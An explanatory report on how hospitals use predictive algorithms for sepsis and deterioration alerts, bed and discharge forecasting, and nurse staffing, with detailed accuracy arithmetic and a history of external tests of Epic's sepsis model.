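# Failures of deployed hospital operations algorithms and what they teach about oversight

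## How hospitals use algorithms to manage beds, alerts, staffing and queues

A hospital operations algorithm is software that predicts, ranks or schedules to help allocate a hospital's beds, staff, attention or places in a queue. It affects who gets seen, by whom, where and how soon, whereas software that reads X-rays helps diagnose patients. Most of these systems draw on the electronic health record (EHR), the database in which staff enter vital signs, test results, orders and notes. Many come from the hospital's EHR vendor, the largest of which in the United States is Epic Systems.

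Published accounts repeatedly describe hospitals using algorithms for four purposes: warning staff that a patient is getting worse, forecasting beds and discharges, planning nurse staffing, and ranking people who are waiting. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 69% of American hospitals used predictive models, based on a national survey that ran from April to October 2025. On a separate question about uses, 70% reported predicting inpatients' risks, such as falls or sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), 59% used AI to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up, and 53% used it to help with scheduling, for example by predicting missed appointments.

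A year earlier, in 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive models, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). The lower 2025 figure does not mean use has fallen, because the two figures were calculated differently. The 2024 survey covered only models inside the EHR or launched from it, and its analysis excluded hospitals that answered "don't know". The analysis of 2025 data included models outside the EHR and counted "don't know" as not using them. The 2024 survey is still the better guide to how use varies between hospitals. It found that 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive models, compared with 37% of independent ones. Of the hospitals using them, 80% had at least one model from their EHR vendor, so a fault in one vendor's model can affect many hospitals at once.

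### One patient, four uses

This section describes systems from different hospitals, roughly in the order that a 74-year-old woman would encounter them if she came to an emergency department with a fever and a cough.

*Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing*, by Hu, Chan and colleagues, describes a two-stage forecast of patient numbers at a large adult emergency department. Columbia Business School's *AI driven nurse staffing can cut costs and maintain patient access* explains that the first stage sets baseline staffing weeks ahead from historical patterns. The second updates the forecast close to each shift so that managers can decide whether to bring in more nurses. The average forecast error was about 13% at the first stage and 12% at the second. Other staffing programs build the roster, matching shifts to staffing needs and nurses' preferences.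 *Digital Innovations in Nursing Workforce Management*, a 2026 review, found both types among its 14 primary studies.

At the front desk, a nurse records a patient's complaint and vital signs, such as temperature and blood pressure. The tool evaluated in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* combines these with the patient's age, sex, known medical problems and way of arriving. It estimates the risk that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, the risk that they will need emergency surgery, and the probability that they will be admitted. It then recommends a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Patients with a high enough value for either of the first two risks are placed in level 1 or 2, and the rest are sorted into levels 3 to 5 by their probability of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with a short explanation, and may choose another level. When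 staff depart from a system's recommendation, it is called an override.

*Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients* (King, Farrington and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built for a London teaching hospital that emails a forecast to bed planners four times a day. The system estimates each emergency department patient's probability of admission from whatever their record holds at that moment. It combines those probabilities into a forecast of the number of admissions, allowing for how long admission usually takes and adding an estimate for people who have not yet arrived. The planners can do little with one patient's probability, but they need to know how many beds to find by midnight. The system's forecasts of that number were off by 4.0 admissions on average, compared with 6.5 for the usual method, a six-week rolling average.

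*Development and validation of a machine learning model* (Mahyoub, Dougherty and colleagues, 2024) describes a discharge model at Virtua Health in New Jersey. Eighteen hours after admission, the model estimates whether a patient will leave within one, two, three or four days or stay for five or more. The resulting date appears beside the clinicians' own estimate on the list that staff review on daily rounds. The model runs only once per patient, so it does not revise the date later.

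In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) studied the Epic Deterioration Index at Stanford Hospital. The index combines 31 measures from a patient's record into a score between 0 and 100, which is recalculated every 15 minutes. When a score reached 65, the system alerted both the nurse and the physician. They were supposed to hold a short structured meeting, use a checklist of possible causes, and consider preventive steps, but they did not have to take any particular step.

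### From record to action

All of these systems depend on the same series of steps, any of which can fail. Staff enter data, software turns the data into a score, the system notifies staff if the score is above a set level called the alert threshold, and someone acts on the notification or doesn't.

A hospital algorithm can fail because of its data, since a model has only what staff have recorded. King and colleagues note that a patient in the resuscitation area may have frequent observations while someone in the waiting room has none. Live data can also differ from the model's training data. At Virtua, the discharge model's F1 score, which combines the share of true cases caught with the share of positive predictions that were right, fell from 53% in testing to 44% in use. Mahyoub and colleagues suspect several causes, including that the live system read from a different database than the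 one used in training.

The score itself may be inaccurate at a particular hospital. Patients and measurement methods differ between hospitals and change over time. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) concludes from this that a model that performs well at one site cannot be assumed to perform well at another.

The threshold for an alert also affects how much work staff have to do. Hospitals in Britain use a bedside score called NEWS-2, and guidelines recommend calling for a medical review when it reaches 5. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* reports concern that applying this rule without filtering the alerts would overwhelm on-call doctors. Some hospitals therefore let senior ward nurses cancel an alert, and nurses may also call for help when they are worried about a patient who scores below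 5.

Outcomes also depend on how staff respond to alerts. They may do too little. *Successfully initiating an escalation of care in acute ward settings* cites rates of failure to escalate, meaning failure to call in specialist help for a worsening patient, of between 10% and 50%. It also cites evidence that some patients reach intensive care without having triggered any alert, a problem that answering alerts more diligently would not fix. Staff may also do too much. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* recounts how a sepsis flag came up in a Nevada emergency department for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. The charge nurse, following protocol, told a nurse named Adam Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart had noticed a dialysis catheter and refused, fearing that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid and that it would end up in her lungs. A physician who overheard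 the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. This is one nurse's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case. As he tells it, the flag indicated possible sepsis, the protocol turned that into an order, and overriding the order depended on someone at the bedside being willing to refuse.

### Measuring accuracy

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 have sepsis. An alert flags 60% of the patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it.

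| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| No alert | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Unlike these two figures, the positive predictive value (PPV) measures how often an alert is correct. Here 30 of the 125 flagged patients have sepsis, or 24%. The number needed to evaluate is 1 divided by PPV, so staff must check about four flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Checking every flagged patient would still miss 20 of the 50 cases.

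PPV depends on how common the condition is (its prevalence) as well as on the model:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

On a ward where 25 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, the same alert finds 15 of them and raises about 98 false alarms. PPV drops to 13%, and staff must check between seven and eight patients per true case, even though the model and its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. A hospital whose patients are healthier than those at the hospital where the developers tested the software should expect a similar drop.

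Real figures can be worse than those in the invented example. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists results for the Deterioration Index from a 2024 study by Edelson at seven Yale New Haven hospitals. With the threshold at 41, sensitivity was 50% and specificity 91%, close to the invented example, but PPV was only 6%, or about 17 alerts per true case. (Those numbers imply a prevalence of roughly 1%.) Raising the threshold to 54 increased PPV to 14% but reduced sensitivity to 24%. A hospital can therefore raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but it will miss more patients unless it also gets a better model.

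Vendors and researchers most often quote the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. In the example, pairing each of the 50 sepsis patients with each of the 950 others gives 47,500 pairs, and the AUROC is the share in which the sepsis patient has the higher score. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The AUROC is useful for comparing models, but it is a poor guide to workload because it does not depend on prevalence. In the Yale New Haven study, the AUROC was a respectable 0.80, but 94% of the alerts at the lower threshold were false.

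The AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every predicted risk doesn't change it. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients it gives a 20% risk will turn out to be cases. Van Calster and colleagues cite EuroSCORE, which predicts in-hospital deaths after heart surgery. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 in British and Irish data from 2001 to 2011, but by the end of that period the model predicted that 7.6% of patients would die, and 2.8% did.

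How much poor calibration matters depends on how a hospital uses the model. A poorly calibrated model can still rank patients correctly for a triage queue. The London bed forecast adds up probabilities, so if each is twice what it should be, planners will prepare twice as many beds as they need. Inflated risk estimates also push more patients over an alert's fixed threshold.

### Proxy targets

All these measures compare a model's output with a recorded outcome, which is rarely exactly what the hospital cares about. A proxy target is a measurable quantity that a model predicts instead, such as a patient's cost of care rather than their need for care.

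The Deterioration Index was built to predict when patients get worse, defined as a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care, a cardiac arrest or a death. The first two are decisions by staff, so a patient who declined unnoticed and then recovered is not counted as getting worse, but one whom a cautious doctor moved to intensive care is. The model is therefore trained, to some degree, to predict when clinicians react.

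At Virtua the gap is wider. Mahyoub and colleagues use the geometric mean length of stay for the patient's diagnosis group as their target, an average that very long stays affect less. They cite as a strength that the model's predictions came within 0.12 days of this benchmark on average, but actual stays ran 0.56 days over it. A model can therefore do well against the target and still predict the wrong discharge date for a patient. The benchmark may be a sensible goal for planning a discharge, but a family arranging a ride home needs to know when the patient will actually leave.

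Scheduling software also has targets, in the form of quantities to minimise. Park and Newbold (2026), in *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine*, argue that some of the most capable staffing tools already minimise labour cost, subject to limits on recorded indicators. They worry about patients whose decline would not show up in those indicators in time. They offer this as a hypothesis and report no case of it. It is still a reason to ask, of any proxy, who is missed because the quantity measured differs from the outcome wanted. Every predictive model has some such difference, and many are harmless.

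### What counts as failure

People mean different things when they say a hospital algorithm "failed", and each meaning requires different evidence. Four meanings matter for the cases that follow.

One kind of failure is measured inaccuracy, where tests on real patients show that a model performs worse than its makers reported, or too badly to be useful. Epic's original sepsis model is the best-known example. Another kind is harm, where a patient ends up worse off because of the system's output or what staff did in response to it. Losing a place in a queue to someone who needed it less counts as harm. Hart's patient was a near miss. Harm is much harder to establish than inaccuracy because it requires knowing what would have happened otherwise.

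A hospital may also stop using a system. UC Davis Health introduced a chest-worn sensor called BioButton in its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023 and dropped it after a pilot of about a year, Scientific American reports. A nurse on the unit found its alerts vague, and the hospital said they offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Although the product failed, its withdrawal was arguably a success for the hospital, which ran a trial and acted on the result.

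The last meaning, a claimed benefit that nobody has shown, is the easiest to overlook. In 2023, with its discharge model running, Virtua recorded 13,883 fewer excess days (days beyond the benchmark stay) than in 2022, a fall of 19%. There was no comparison group, and the hospital had brought in other technology alongside the model. The fall may be real, and the model may have caused part of it, but nobody can tell how much from the two years' totals.

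## The Epic Sepsis Model: widely used before it was independently tested

About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis. Prompt treatment improves survival, but early signs such as a fast heartbeat and shortness of breath fit many other illnesses. Epic built the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff before the diagnosis is obvious. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it by 2021, when independent researchers published the first large test of it.

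Version 1 was a penalised logistic regression. In a logistic regression each input x has a weight b, and the probability p of sepsis follows from the weighted sum:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The software fits the weights to past patients but penalizes large ones, so an input keeps a large weight only if it improves the fit considerably. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic fitted the weights to about 405,000 patient encounters (visits or hospital stays) from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The inputs included vital signs, laboratory results, existing conditions, procedures and medications. The output was a score from 0 to 100. Every hospital received the same weights.

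To fit such a model, Epic had to decide which past patients had sepsis and when it began. Karandeep Singh, a physician and informatics researcher who helped lead the 2021 test, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted patients whom hospitals had billed for sepsis. It set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Both are proxy targets. Billing habits differ between hospitals and even between services in one hospital, and a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised does not count as a case. Singh objected that the model had learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians noticed, at the time they noticed it.

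The model spread quickly partly because hospitals that already ran Epic's record system could add it easily, and federal rules on such software were loose. Financial incentives may also have helped. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* relays a finding by the health news outlet STAT that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its algorithms. An "honor roll" programme that began in 2017 was part of the same push. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* recounts that when Singh's employer, which had a licence, asked him to chair a committee on machine learning, he found that no independent group had validated the model.

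There had been one earlier test, with an Epic employee among its authors. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) compared the model with an existing early warning score at five Colorado hospitals in 2017. Epic's model did better, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.62 and a PPV of 44% against 33%. But Bennett and colleagues also identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, which put it at 18% of hospitalisations. The score reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff had first drawn blood for a lactate test, which doctors often order because they suspect sepsis. This delay was an early sign of trouble, although part of it arose because the model did not run in the emergency departments and the typical patient got a first score only seven hours after admission.

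### The 2021 Michigan study

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues examined 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The software had calculated a score every 15 minutes. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis if the record met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it contained a diagnosis code as well as two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ dysfunction that occurred within six hours of each other.

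By this definition, 2,552 hospitalisations involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 reported in Epic's information sheet. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. The other figures in the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
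| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was 843 ÷ 2,552, or 33%. PPV was 843 ÷ 6,971, or 12%, so staff would have needed to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Much of the drop from Colorado's PPV of 44% comes from lower prevalence. Even with the sensitivity and specificity seen in Colorado, the model would have had a PPV of about 20% at Michigan, where sepsis by the stricter definition was much rarer.

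The researchers also examined whether the alerts would have given doctors new information. Of the 843 sepsis patients the model caught, 183 had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 alerts. Those 183 are 7% of all sepsis patients, not 7% of the patients whose sepsis clinicians had missed, as some news reports said, including MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021). Healthcare Innovation reported that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed received timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who did not. The model therefore flagged 183 of the roughly 870 patients who were treated late, or 21%, which is better than 7% but still poor for a tool meant to find these patients.

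Epic disputed the conclusions in the statement that Jercich reported. The company argued that the researchers had tested a hypothetical configuration without the tuning that hospitals do before deployment. It said that their low threshold suited a rapid response team willing to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. It also said that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients, and that customers had "complete transparency" into how it worked.

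Hospitals do adjust the alert threshold, and one that Aquino described set it at 6 in the emergency department and 8 on the wards. But Michigan used a threshold of 6 in practice, which was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have reduced the 6,128 false alarms but added to the 1,709 missed cases. Changing the threshold also doesn't affect the AUROC. Singh offered a better defence of Epic. He said the company's own analysis was not wrong, because it had used a different definition of sepsis and its onset, though he thought that definition was of little use to hospitals or patients.

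Epic also told reporters that sepsis deaths at Prisma Health in South Carolina fell after the health system adopted the model. Healthcare Innovation reported a 4% drop, and Epic cited 22% in a statement to Becker's Hospital Review a month later. The two figures may describe the same result, first in percentage points and then as a relative reduction.

### Alerts that followed a doctor's suspicion

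The model had a poor AUROC, and many of its correct alerts came too late to help. The late alerts can be easy to miss when accuracy is reported as a single figure.

Suppose a patient arrives at 8:00 with a fever and gets a low score. At 9:00 a doctor suspects a serious infection and orders a lactate test, blood cultures (a test for bacteria in the blood) and antibiotics. The model uses medications as inputs, so once the antibiotics are in the record, the next score rises above 6 and triggers an alert. At 10:00 new laboratory results complete the formal definition of sepsis. An evaluator who counts every score before 10:00 will record the alert as a correct early prediction, even though the doctor learned nothing from it.

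Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain traces of the answer. Epic's training target made it more likely, since the company had dated the onset of sepsis by the same kind of clinical action that the model used as an input.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how the model's performance changed when later scores were excluded. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan from October 2018 to December 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis. They calculated the results from each patient's highest score up to a cutoff, using three cutoffs, each earlier than the last.

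| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment or testing for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The result in the last row is slightly worse than chance. Using each patient's highest score may contribute to this, because a sepsis patient whose doctor acts within hours has few scores, while a patient who stays for days without sepsis has hundreds, and so more chances of a high one.

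Leakage probably does not explain the whole fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47, because any model would do worse early in a stay, when the record holds less information. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, with no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. The 0.06 difference is a rough measure of how much Epic's model depended on clinicians' suspicions. Even before the stricter test, Epic's model outperformed the simple one by only 0.02.

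The timing was no better at two county emergency departments in Texas, where Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues found a median warning time of zero minutes (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024).

Epic responded to the Kamran study by citing evidence from other hospitals. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that published work had linked the model to 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and to patients receiving antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, without an increase in antibiotic use.

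The claim about deaths is weak. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a study that compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alert. That study identified sepsis patients through billing codes, so if an alert campaign leads staff to diagnose and bill milder cases, the death rate among sepsis patients will fall even when nobody's outcome changes.

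The claim about antibiotics has firmer support. Staff at MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised project in their emergency department in which the alert went to pharmacists as well as doctors. Yasir Tarabichi, one of its leaders, said in ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* that patients got antibiotics a little under an hour sooner. This suggests that the model does more than repeat what doctors already think, although a message to a pharmacist could also have sped up treatment that someone already had in mind. Another study, which Kamran and colleagues cite, found no improvement in time to antibiotics, so the benefit may depend heavily on who receives the alert and what they do with it.

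### Differences between hospitals

The model often performed better elsewhere than in the two studies at Michigan Medicine, which treats unusually sick patients. Researchers from Michigan, Oregon and Washington University compared its performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022, a period that includes the surge of sepsis alerts in the first months of COVID-19. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

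PPV rises with prevalence when sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but here they apparently did not. In a hospital full of very sick people, patients without sepsis also have fast pulses and abnormal blood tests, so the model has more trouble identifying those who have it. In a podcast interview cited by MedCity News, Anand Habib, a San Francisco physician, described a man with a rapidly worsening lung disease whose breathlessness and fast heart rate set off the sepsis warning two or three times a day.

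Researchers at Northwell Health pooled outside tests of Epic's prediction tools and found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, close to the first Michigan result. Epic responded in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that the studies had mostly tested its first-generation models, and that hospitals can adapt its current sepsis model to their own patients.

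### Version 2

Epic had begun replacing the model in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported from company documents that Epic now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before use and was adopting a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset. Version 2 uses gradient-boosted trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about a patient's data, and the software adds trees one at a time to correct the errors left by earlier ones. The model predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires a suspected infection and a marked worsening in organ function.

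The largest test so far came in February 2026. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own records. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, then measured how many false alarms it raised.

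| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC (whole encounter) | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold giving 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Evaluations per case, sepsis within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Evaluations per case, sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
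| Evaluations per case, sepsis at any later point in the stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

Version 2 is a real improvement. Wong and colleagues also calculated version 1's scores for the same patients, and version 2 performed better at every site and every threshold. Version 1 had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs from 7% to 14%. This comparison is much fairer than comparing version 2's AUROC of 0.92 with version 1's 0.63 in the original 2021 Michigan study, because version 1 also looked better at some of these sites than it had in that study.

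The timing problem was also smaller. When the researchers counted only scores recorded before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or cultures, the AUROC fell by about 0.02 and stayed between 0.80 and 0.90.

Copying another hospital's threshold is risky. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would get many more false alarms if it used Michigan's 14. To find the right threshold, a hospital has to validate the model locally by testing it on its own patients.

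The 60% figure also overstates the share of all sepsis cases that the model catches. Version 2 gives unreliable scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count result yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour without a blood count result. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model catches 60% of the remaining 70%, it warns of about 42% of the hospital's sepsis cases.

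Many hospitals have not switched to version 2. Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

### Why a high AUROC can come with 69 checks per case

At Emory, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 for sepsis within the next four hours, but staff would still have had to respond to 24 high scores to find one such case. At Michigan, where the AUROC was 0.75, they would have had to respond to 69.

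The software produces a new score every 15 minutes, and on a four-hour horizon each score counts as a separate prediction. A high score is correct only if sepsis begins within four hours. Most patients never develop sepsis, and those who do may spend days in hospital first, so few scores come shortly before onset. Emory's published figures imply that about 300 of every 100,000 scores came in the four hours before onset. The threshold flagged 44% of these, or about 132, and 3% of the other 99,700, or about 2,990. Staff would have had about 3,120 high scores to look at, roughly 24 for each correct one.

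The AUROC does not depend on how rare sepsis is. At Emory, a score recorded shortly before sepsis was higher than a randomly chosen other score 86% of the time. But there were more than 300 other scores for each pre-sepsis score, so if even a small share of them triggered alerts, false alerts would outnumber true ones.

Some of the 24 evaluations flag patients who do develop sepsis, but too early to count on the four-hour horizon. If a patient's score passes the threshold ten hours before sepsis starts, the high scores in the first six hours all count as false. Over the whole stay, the four sites needed between four and eight evaluations per case. The whole-stay figure is more useful to a hospital that wants to put patients on a watchlist, and the four-hour figure to one that expects a nurse to act immediately on each alert.

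Hospitals can also silence repeat alerts. Wong and colleagues found that suppressing further alerts for eight hours after each one greatly reduced the total number of alerts. This matters because staff who see mostly false alarms respond less. Suppressing repeats did not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

### How the measure changes the verdict

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) scored version 2 in two ways on the same 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. The trial was silent, meaning the model ran on live data but staff did not see its output, and it used the standard version without local tuning.

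The first method, common in medical journals, gave each hospitalisation one score. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. The second method compared the score at each hour of the stay with whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

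Tuttle and colleagues argue that the first method overstates the model's performance. It does not count false alarms that a sepsis patient set off days earlier. It also favors the model because patients without sepsis went home after a median of 4.7 hours, leaving little time for a false alarm, while sepsis patients stayed for nearly a week. The hour-by-hour method is closer to what a nurse experiences, though its results depend on the chosen window.

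The 0.62 that Tuttle and colleagues found is also well below the 0.75 to 0.86 that Wong and colleagues found on short horizons. Local tuning probably accounts for some of the gap. The method of calculation may account for more, because Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay and then averaged the results. Most sepsis in their data began within 12 hours of arrival, so if an evaluator pools all hours together, a model's measured performance can improve just because it gives higher scores to new arrivals.

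Wong and colleagues recommend silencing alerts to reduce the burden on staff, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silencing after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early on, and that silencing then hides the later, correct alert. A hospital that silences alerts should therefore test the model with silencing switched on.

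Results depend just as much on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues silently tested a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based system of nine hospitals, using three standard definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals' sepsis care, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition. But PPV was lower under the Medicare definition (6.8%), which fewer than half as many patients met, than under Sepsis-3 (11.4%).

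The AUROC also depends on which patients without sepsis are included. Two-thirds of the Boston encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and most of those patients are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, who are the ones a ward team would want advice about, the Sepsis-3 AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

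Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test of predictions made before treatment. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, they found no loss of accuracy when they counted only scores from before clinicians ordered cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But the AUROC dropped to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. They concluded that version 2 had largely avoided its predecessor's problem, which seems right for antibiotics but less certain for lactate.

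Sepsis-3 still depends on what clinicians do. In these studies, a suspected infection meant that someone had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis went unrecognised and untreated could not count as a case, and an alert for that patient could not count as correct. The definition may also start the clock too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3. All eight patients had sepsis, so the survey cannot show how many other patients the same clinicians would have treated needlessly. But at three of Wong and colleagues' four sites, version 2's median warning before Sepsis-3 onset was between 2 and 7.5 hours. By the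 surveyed clinicians' judgement, many of its correct alerts would have arrived after treatment should have begun.

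## Deterioration alerts and the staff who must answer them

A single false sepsis alert is a minor interruption. Somebody checks the patient, finds nothing new and goes back to work. But staff who make many of these checks lose time and learn to expect false alarms. The same problems affect alerts for deterioration in general, meaning any decline that may end in intensive care, cardiac arrest or death. Hospitals have good reason to want such warnings. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* cites an estimate that links 15% of avoidable hospital deaths to a failure to recognise or act on deterioration.

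### How staff learn to discount alerts

Alert fatigue is the decline in staff response when alerts are frequent and mostly false. It happens partly because staff have limited time. A nurse who answers an alert puts off other work, so as alerts multiply, nurses respond later or less thoroughly.

Staff also learn to expect false alerts. At the Yale New Haven hospitals, 6% of the Epic Deterioration Index's alerts were true at the lower threshold. Anyone who answered ten of them would have a 54% chance of finding no true case (0.94^10, if the alerts are independent). A nurse who then assumes that the eleventh is false will usually be right. The habit is reasonable for any single alert, but it is dangerous because true alerts look the same as false ones.

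Most research on staff response concerns bedside monitors, which sound an alarm when a pulse, breathing rate or oxygen level crosses a limit. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites counts of 950 to 987 alarms per patient per day, or about 40 an hour. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* classified intensive care nurses' responses before and after they received a manual on handling alarms. Before the manual, 61% of responses were ineffective, meaning the nurse responded late or silenced, ignored or switched off the alarm without looking into its cause. Afterwards, 53% were still ineffective.

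Those numbers show that poor responses are common, but not that the volume of alarms causes them. *MEWS++* cites more direct evidence from research in which staff took longer to respond as alarms that needed no action became more common. But busy shifts could partly explain that result, because they produce more alarms and leave staff less time to answer them.

### From alerts to nurse-minutes

Prediction alerts are much rarer than monitor alarms. *P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of a deterioration model in the intensive care unit of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia from January to April 2026. The model scored each child every 30 minutes and muted further alerts for 12 hours after each one. Its alerts preceded 73% of 99 emergencies, such as cardiac arrests and unplanned intubations, by 1 to 24 hours. The unit's existing rule-based tool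 caught 39%, and staff identified 23% in their twice-daily meetings. However, only 4% of the model's alerts came before an emergency, compared with 10% of the warnings from the staff meetings.

The model produced 0.21 alerts per patient per day on average. A hospital can turn that into a workload:

alerts per shift = patients × alerts per patient per day × (shift length in hours ÷ 24)

The unit has about 100 beds. If all are full, a 12-hour shift brings 100 × 0.21 × 0.5, or 10.5 alerts. If each check takes ten minutes, nurses spend a total of 105 minutes per shift on alerts. Only one alert in 25 is true, so they spend 250 minutes, just over four hours, for each true one.

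The burden of answering alerts depends on who does it. A single response nurse would lose 15% of the shift. If every nurse looked after two patients and answered only their alerts, each would lose about two minutes. But each nurse would get an alert only about once every five shifts and a true one about once every 120 shifts, which is most of a working year, so they would have almost no experience of the alert being right.

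A higher alert threshold saves staff time but misses more true cases. The table uses the same arithmetic to estimate both effects for 100 true cases, based on the Yale New Haven results for the Deterioration Index and again assuming ten minutes per check.

| | Threshold 41 | Threshold 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases caught | 50 | 24 |
| Cases missed | 50 | 76 |
| Alerts to check | 833 | 171 |
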